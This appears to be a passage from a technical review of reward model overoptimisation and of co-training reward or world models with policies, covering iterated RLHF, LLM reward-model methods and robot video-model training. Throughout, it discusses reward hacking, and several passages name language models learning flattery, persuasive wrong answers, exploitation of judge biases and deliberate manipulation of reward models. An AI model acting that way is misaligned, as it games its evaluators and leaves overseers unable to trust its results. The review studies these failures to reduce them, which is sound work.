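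Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the reward model they used as the judge had 7 billion. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most settings eight times.

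In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed from round to round but levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the comparisons:

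| Training data for the new reward model | Amount of data in round 4 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest comparisons only | same as in round 1 | much better than a single round |
| Sample from all rounds | same as in round 1 | slightly better than newest only |
| All comparisons pooled | four times as much | best, mainly at divergences of 50 to 200 |

The first row is the best evidence that retraining itself works. That reward model had no more data than the one in round 1, so the improvement must come from which answers the judge compared, though this setting had only four runs. Pooling probably does best mainly because it supplies more data, since a mixture of old and new comparisons did little better than the same number of new ones alone.

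In the earlier example with three actions, a model that kept only its newest data alternated between two actions forever. The language models did nothing this extreme, possibly because their answers stay varied enough that the newest comparisons also cover some of the old mistakes.

Combining the reward models from all rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did not clearly improve on using only the newest one. With larger reward models, some combinations did nearly as well as pooling.

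### Restart the policy or continue?

The choice of starting policy made a bigger difference. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued with the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four. They blame a loss of variety in its answers. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights led to steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover.

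Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that the policy continues from round to round and that each round covers only a small part of the distance. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough for the first policy to pass its peak, so their result may be weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks. The Atari agents also continued without restarts, and they recovered from their exploits, perhaps because new comparisons kept arriving before an exploit came to dominate their behavior. Continuing with the same policy may well be safe if the rounds are short, and Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping early when the policy is not restarted.

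Restarting the policy each round discards what it learned in the last one, so it has to reach the same quality again. In the remedy that worked for simulated robots, Qiao and colleagues instead reset the environment model and kept the agent. Wolf and colleagues trained every new reward model from the same starting network, so their most reliable version resets both the reward model and the policy.

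### Updating both within one run

Recent methods shorten the retraining rounds until they update the policy and reward model together at nearly every step. These methods differ mostly in where the reward model gets its new information.

In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the policy solves mathematics problems, and a reward model scores each solution by comparing it with the reference answer. A rule-based checker alone would be too strict. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, but it missed another 204 correct solutions because it couldn't read answers in an unusual format.

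Cooper therefore uses the checker only where it is reliable. In each step, the policy writes several solutions and trains on the reward model's scores. The program then picks one solution that the checker accepted, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model trains to score the original above the altered copy. This schedule is simultaneous in the sense used earlier, because the reward model trains on solutions that the policy wrote before it was updated.

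Hong and colleagues report better results than with a fixed reward model or with the checker alone, but the gain they highlight is small, 0.54% in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Part of the reason may be that the altered copies come from a different language model. If the policy finds a wrong solution that the reward model scores highly, that solution never enters the reward model's training data as a negative example, so retraining doesn't directly correct the exploit.

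*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an alternating schedule for general preferences. A simulated judge chooses between answers, the reward model is updated, and the policy then trains on the updated model. Versions without a reward model did somewhat better than training on comparisons collected in advance, but could not match this schedule. The paper also reports that earlier methods of this kind collapse after a certain number of batches, even though they keep receiving fresh judgements. Lowering the learning rate prevents the collapse but reduces performance, while a small change to the policy's update rule prevents it without that loss.

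Another approach gives the reward model information about the policy itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) introduces R2M, in which the reward model also takes the policy's hidden states as input. These are the internal numbers from which the policy produces its answer. The paper's motivating example is a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The hidden states change during training, and R2M uses them to adapt the scores as the policy changes. However, because the hidden states belong to the policy, training could shape them to raise the score, a bit like how Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to steer its model's memory.

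*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model on the policy's new answers without new labels. That can make its scores on those answers more consistent, but it probably can't reveal that people dislike something the reward model scores highly, because it adds no new data about what people prefer. Refitting the arm's model to the same 80 reaches achieved so little for the same reason: it added no new data about the arm.

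The newest method leaves the reward model unchanged during training and adds penalties to its scores. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the policy's answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for each. A second model judges every answer and applies the penalties. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, training without penalties raised the reward model's score continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined and the bad habits spread to most answers. With penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better benchmark results.

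Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, and the penalties still helped. This is consistent with the results from the frozen Atari models, where correcting the known exploits left others for the next agent to find.

### Errors that the judge shares

All of these corrections depend on a judge who recognises the bad answer. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the measured share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the reward model has a small chance of learning the right order by luck. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model will almost certainly learn the wrong order. The policy is then trained to get the higher score, so a judge who is wrong 60% of the time can produce a policy that gives the wrong answer every time.

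Retraining also changes which errors remain. Suppose a policy has found ten tricks that raise its score without improving its answers, and the judge can detect eight of them. After a few rounds of retraining, the reward model penalises those eight, and the policy relies on the other two. The judge then finds no faults in the policy's answers, although they may be no better than before.

In their 2018 Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used human judges as well as the program, and the agents did clearly worse with the human judges in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The judges tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this misled the reward model and created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour. The agents and their reward models trained together throughout, yet the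 new comparisons didn't get the agents out of these pits, presumably because the judges kept rewarding the same thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges also penalised the character's death, which the game's score doesn't. Retraining can't resolve this disagreement about the goal.

Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. For language models, *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) cites studies in which policies learned to give persuasive but incorrect answers, to flatter the user, or to exploit the biases of a language model judge. Exploiting the judge's biases is a concern for methods like Baldo and colleagues', in which language models both find the bad habits and penalise them.

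Experiments with a synthetic judge can't measure any of this, because the judge's verdict counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned in 2022 that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Finding errors that the judge shares with the reward model requires evidence from another source, such as an answer key in mathematics. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues used external benchmarks, which revealed a decline that the reward model's score did not show. But if those benchmarks rely on a judge that makes the same errors, they will miss them too.

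## How well does co-training work for current robot and language agents?

Most current systems that train robots inside a learned video model use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. The VLA first learns by imitating human demonstrations. It then trains in the video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each command. A judge, usually a separate network, decides from the predicted frames whether the robot has succeeded, which adds another problem because the judge is scoring events that never happened.

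As in any learned environment, a false reward can come from an error in the predicted frames or in the judgement of them, and a better judge helps only when the frames are right.

Several of these systems train the policy with GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task and compares them. Each attempt's score is usually its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores 2.65 and the seven failures score −0.38 each. If seven succeed, each success scores only 0.38. A single false success therefore does the most harm early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds.

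### One refit, halfway through

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, refit the video model only once. (This is not the Jiang of the 2015 work on planning horizons.) Their main tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in suites of ten, so "real" attempts here are attempts in a hand-written simulator. For each suite, the schedule is:

1. The starting policy makes 1,500 real attempts, and the video model trains on them.
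2. The policy trains entirely inside the video model.
3. The improved policy makes another 1,000 real attempts, and the video model trains further on those.
4. The policy trains again in the refined model.

WoVR limits how far errors can build up by starting some rollouts shortly before the point where the initial policy tends to fail. This resembles MBPO's short rollouts from real states. The video model also takes the first real frame of the episode as input at every step, which keeps the scene from drifting. WoVR doesn't estimate how reliable each prediction is. Its judge is a small image classifier that registers success when the predicted probability of success is 50% or more.

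Jiang and colleagues also ran the comparison that most of this field lacks, a model fitted once against an updated one with the same amount of real data:

| Real attempts used for the video model | Success, average of two suites |
| --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |
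| The same, but all rollouts begin at the start of the episode | 79.7% |

The last 1,000 attempts raised the success rate by 1.7 points when they came from the starting policy and by 6.7 points when they came from the improved one. This is good evidence for the correction that co-training relies on. But 27.5 of the 32.5 points gained came from using the frozen model, and updating it added only the other 5.

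The training curves show that the refit narrowed the gap between success rates in the video model and in LIBERO. Before the refit, the rate in the video model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind.

Jiang and colleagues also tested WoVR on two physical robot arms, with three tasks each and 30 attempts per task. On a Franka arm, success rose from 51% to 80%. On an AgileX Piper arm, which has less precise control, it rose from 16% to 29%, a gain of about twice its standard error. WMPO, an earlier method that trains the policy in a fixed video model, reached 64.5% and 19%. The tests didn't include a frozen version of WoVR, so they don't show how much of the gain came from updating the video model.

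### Keeping only the imagined successes

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) runs all its experiments on a physical Franka arm, which has to stack blocks, open a book, wipe marks off a whiteboard, scoop snacks into a bowl and draw a circle. In each round, the policy makes 50 real attempts at each kind of task. The video model then trains on all the real attempts so far, mixed with an older and much larger robot dataset to prevent overfitting. Next, the policy makes 500 imagined attempts per task in the updated model. A vision-language model judges which of these succeed, and the policy learns to imitate them along with the real successes.

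This optimises less aggressively than GRPO, because the policy only copies attempts it could already produce. The filter still keeps any attempt that looks successful, so the quality of the result depends on how often failed attempts look successful.

Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded actions in the video model. Of 50 short clips of the real robot handling objects, 30 showed successes and 20 showed failures. A video model trained further only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. When the training also included the policy's own attempts, the model showed only 1 of the 20 failures as a success, but it showed 4 of the 30 successes as failures, up from 2.

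That difference matters a lot for a weak policy. The starting policy drew a proper circle in 22% of its attempts. If the error rates from the clips applied to whole drawings, the filter would treat the 500 imagined attempts roughly like this:

| Video model trained on | Attempts kept | Kept attempts that would really fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert demonstrations | 317 | 215 (68%) |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 115 | 20 (17%) |

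The updated model supplies far fewer examples, but most of them are real successes. (One error in 20 clips is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be several times higher.)

The calculation assumes a perfect judge, but when Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language model whether the robot had succeeded, it misclassified 8 of 18 failed attempts as successes. They therefore count an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this greatly reduced false successes. But they fine-tuned the judge only on data from the first round, so in the second round they used the old judge with a new policy and an updated video model.

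The success rates, averaged over the five tasks with 50 real attempts at each, were:

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLAW | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Imitating real successes only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |

Both methods used the same number of real attempts, and the final difference of 11.6 points is more than three times its standard error, so the imagined attempts were useful on a physical robot, which is harder to establish than a gain in a simulator. Guo and colleagues didn't train a second-round policy in the first round's video model, so the result doesn't show whether the model had to be updated for the second round.

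### Learning from near misses

Demonstrations mostly show successes, so they give a video model little training in distinguishing a firm grasp from one that misses by a centimetre. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately collect near misses. They first train their video model on 35,000 simulated recordings of successes and failures in 23 tasks. For each new task, they then add about 50 successes and 50 near misses.

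The reward predictor is a small extra output of the video model, computed from the same internal values that produce the frames. Training the two together also improved the frames. When a physical arm had to place a cup on a plate, success or failure in the generated video matched the real outcome in 90% of test clips. This fell to 80% without the reward predictor's training signal, and to 54%, close to chance, without near misses in the training data.

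When the policy is weak, many predicted successes can be false even if the predicted reward is 90% accurate. For the cup task, the predicted reward was right in 94% of test clips, and the starting policy succeeded in 13% of its attempts. If the reward is wrong equally often on successes and failures, about 29% of the predicted successes are false. For pushing a cube into a dustpan, where accuracy was 78% and the starting success rate was 27%, the same assumption implies that 44% are false.

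The cube task did produce reward hacking. After the first round, the policy had settled on bad habits such as moving in front of the cube, because the video model didn't represent those positions precisely enough. Liu and colleagues added attempts by this policy to the training data and refitted the model, and the next policy pushed more precisely. With 30 physical attempts per task, the results were:

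| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Liu and colleagues restart the policy from its original version in every round, as in the most reliable schedule for language model rewards, so the second policy didn't do better simply because it continued from the first. But the second video model had more real data as well as newer data, and there is no comparison with a frozen model trained on the same amount, so the extra data alone might explain the improvement. The evidence that the second round helped is also weak. Over both tasks, success rose from 23 of 60 attempts to 31 of 60, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. The improvement over both rounds, from 12 of 60 to 31 of 60, is much clearer.

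On six simulated LIBERO tasks, one round of training in the video model raised average success from 83% to 96%. Training in LIBERO itself, with its true rewards, gave 98–99%, averaged over whole suites rather than those six tasks. So on these fairly short tasks, there was only a small gap between training in the learned environment and training in the simulator. Liu and colleagues didn't attempt the long tasks, because the quality of the generated video dropped severely after about 300 frames.

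Another result suggests that a policy can learn well from a judge with low average accuracy. When Liu and colleagues had a general vision-language model judge the same generated frames, it was right in 58% of the test clips for one LIBERO task, compared with 90% for their own judge. Yet a policy trained with rewards from a model of this kind reached 88% success on that task, compared with 92% for one trained with their judge. Perhaps the model's mistakes were too irregular for the policy to exploit.

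### Weighting predictions by estimated trust

Fresh data makes a video model better on average, but some of its rollouts will still be wrong. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) introduces MERL, which updates the model often and sets how much the policy learns from each prediction. Each round uses only six real attempts, totalling at most 3,072 steps. After each round, MERL updates the video model and a judge that predicts progress towards success on a scale from 0 to 1.

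It then replays stored real actions in the updated model and combines the errors in the frames and in the progress scores into one number ε. This gives a confidence

χ = 1 / (1 + (ε / ε_ref)^κ)

where ε_ref is a reference level and κ sets how sharply confidence falls as the error grows. The confidence determines how much the imagined data count in the policy's training, from 5% to 95%, and how long the rollouts are, from 8 to 32 steps. With an invented κ of 2, a model with half the reference error gets a weight of 77% and rollouts of 27 steps. A model with twice the reference error gets 23% and 12 steps.

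MERL also weights short pieces of rollout individually. An imagined action has no real outcome to compare with, so another network learns from stored data to estimate how wrong each prediction is. MERL picks pieces with a low estimated error more often and gives them more influence on the policy. The estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.68, falling to 0.64 deeper into a rollout, so they explain a little under half of the variation. They also depend on what the stored data cover, so the network, like an ensemble, can rate a prediction as trustworthy when its error is of a kind that has never occurred in a real attempt.

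The tests use LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed layouts, objects and goals. All the trained versions have the same allowance of real attempts:

| | Without trust weighting | With trust weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen video model | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Updated video model | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| No video model, real rewards only | 77.2% | – |

The starting policy succeeded 30.2% of the time. Updating the model added 2.9 points without the weighting and 4.6 with it. Without the weighting, training with the updated model did no better than training without a model. A one-point difference could easily be chance in a table of single estimates, but the imagined data clearly didn't bring a large benefit by themselves.

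The paper also tests MERL on a physical arm, with 20 attempts at each of two tasks. MERL succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 60% for an updated model without the weighting, a difference of about two standard errors. However, all methods trained only on a fixed set of 50 demonstrations per task. Since no policy collected new data, the experiment tests the weighting but not co-training on a physical robot.

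### How much does updating add?

The four methods differ most in how often they update and how they handle bad predictions:

| | Real attempts per round | Protection against bad predictions | Frozen model at equal real data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WoVR | 1,500, then 1,000 per suite | rollouts that start near likely failures | yes, in simulation |
| VLAW | 50 per kind of task | strict judge, only successes kept | no |
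| World-VLA-Loop | about 100 per task to start with | near misses in the training data | no |
| MERL | 6 | shorter rollouts and lower weights | yes, in simulation |

In comparisons that use equal amounts of real data, updating the video model improves results by about 3 to 5 percentage points. These comparisons were all in simulators. On physical robots, VLAW and World-VLA-Loop both improved from round to round, but neither was compared with a run that kept the video model frozen, so the gain could have come from having more data of any kind.

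All four results come from preprints by the teams that built the methods. The nearest thing to an independent check is in the MERL paper, which adapted WoVR to LIBERO-PRO. Over three training runs, WoVR averaged 77.8%, MERL 79.7%, and a method trained only on real rewards 77.1%. The spread between runs was about one point, so WoVR had no clear advantage over using no video model. (The paper's authors had an interest in MERL coming out ahead, and a method often does worse after somebody else adapts it.)

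The WoVR paper reports a very different result for training only on real rewards. With 2,500 real attempts per suite, average success over four suites rose from 40.5% to just 44.6%, while WoVR reached 69.5%. In the MERL paper, a similar method needed about 620 attempts on average to reach 80% success (65% on the suite with the longest tasks). LIBERO-PRO should be the harder benchmark, so the difference is probably due to how each team ran the training. If the comparison method in the WoVR paper was unusually weak, WoVR's 25-point lead overstates the video model's contribution.

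*WoVR+* (2026) criticises earlier work for either not addressing reliability explicitly or treating reliability problems separately. The MERL table supports the second criticism, since updating and trust weighting helped more together than either did alone.

### Video models that stay fixed

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, instead relies on a large amount of data from the start. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that has since been revised, its world model was trained on 2,500 hours of people playing the game. The policy first learned to imitate the players, then trained entirely inside the world model, with learned rewards for Minecraft tasks. By comparison, if each real attempt in VLAW lasts 20 seconds, a round of 250 attempts adds less than an hour and a half of video to the older robot data.

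Hafner and colleagues still call their model far from a full clone of the game. It has a short memory and predicts the player's inventory imprecisely, which matters for tasks that consist of collecting items. Despite these errors, the agent obtained diamonds in the real game. Presumably the broad recordings covered most situations the policy got into, and starting from imitation kept it near them. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective data from the real game in future work, which would make Dreamer 4 a form of co-training. Nobody knows how much the fixed model limits the agent, because there is no version with an updated model to compare it with.

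Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) also test fixed models in their benchmark, *WorldArena 2.0*. They adapt a video model and a reward model to recordings from a simulator, freeze both, and train a policy in them with GRPO. They then test the policy in the original simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, so a false reward can mislead the training but can't raise the final score. Overall, they find that learned environments improve policies in simulation, but severe gaps remain for physical robots and for tasks with sustained contact. Because the models stay frozen, the benchmark measures how good an environment is at the start, not how well it would respond to correction.

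Another part of the benchmark asks whether good-looking predictions lead to good control. Jin and colleagues gave three video models a simulated sense of touch, and a separate network turned their predictions into actions. PSNR and SSIM are standard measures of how closely the predicted touch images match the real ones, and higher is better for both:

| | PSNR | SSIM | Success, inserting an HDMI plug | Success, lifting a bottle |
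| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan2.2 | 21.26 | 0.746 | 100% | 0% |
| Vidar | 13.97 | 0.278 | 70% | 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 13.36 | 0.456 | 0% | 0% |
| ACT, a policy without a video model | – | – | 20% | 80% |

Genie Envisioner has a higher SSIM than Vidar but never inserts the plug. Jin and colleagues conclude that neither SSIM nor PSNR reliably predicts success. PSNR ranks the three models correctly for the plug, but a random ranking would do that one time in six. All three models fail completely on the bottle, including the one with the best predictions. Three models are far too few for engineers to judge which measure to trust.

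The network that chooses the actions can also cause failures. In a separate test with a bottle, Jin and colleagues gave it the true future frames instead of predicted ones, and it succeeded 66% of the time, so even a perfect video model would have left about a third of the attempts failing. The success rate fell by about half, to 32% with no future frames and 33% with the frames in shuffled order.

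### When the simulator writes text

A language agent that books a flight or searches a database depends on the text returned by a website or tool. A learned simulator can write this text instead, so the agent can practise without using the real service. The simulator can cause false rewards in much the same way as a video model can. It may reply "booking confirmed" to a request with an impossible date, and a judge that reads the conversation will count the task as done.

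An agent can easily exploit random errors in such a simulator by repeating its requests. Suppose the simulator has an independent 5% chance of accepting an invalid request each time the agent sends it. If the agent sends the request 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting it accepted at least once. Training therefore rewards the agent for trying again, even though the real website would reject the request every time.

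Errors also accumulate over a conversation. With the accuracies from the ScienceWorld study in the first section, 68% for the fixed world model and about 85% for the updated ones, and with independent errors, the fixed model would get five steps in a row right 15% of the time and the updated ones 44%. Updating clearly helps, but even the updated models would usually go wrong somewhere in a five-step task. (Many of those errors may be harmless differences in wording.)

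The agent can avoid these false rewards if it acts in the real environment and receives the real reward, with prediction as an additional exercise. Training then minimises

policy loss on real rewards + c × error in predicting the next reply

where c sets the weight of the exercise. If the agent wrongly predicts that the website will accept an impossible date, the website still rejects it, and the agent earns nothing. The rejection then corrects the prediction. The exercise may teach the agent how the website behaves, which would help it choose better actions. It can also waste capacity on details that don't matter, such as the wording of advertisements, so it may slow learning down. But a prediction error can't add to the reward.

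Training a language agent on real conversations is also a form of co-training. According to the overview that describes Dreamer 4, a language model's policy and world model are the same network. Each batch of real conversations can update both at once, and the world model always trains on data from the current policy. However, every training step needs the real service, and avoiding that is the main advantage of a simulator. This method also doesn't protect against wrong rewards from the environment itself, which can occur when a language model judges whether the agent's final answer is helpful.

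Engineers can check a learned simulator the way Guo and colleagues checked their video model, by replaying recorded requests and comparing the outcomes. Invalid requests deserve the most attention, because a simulator that is right about 95% of all requests may still accept half of the invalid ones if only one request in ten is invalid. For software, this check can take little work, because a test copy of a website can return to its starting state automatically. But when such a copy exists, the agent can often train in it directly, without a learned simulator.
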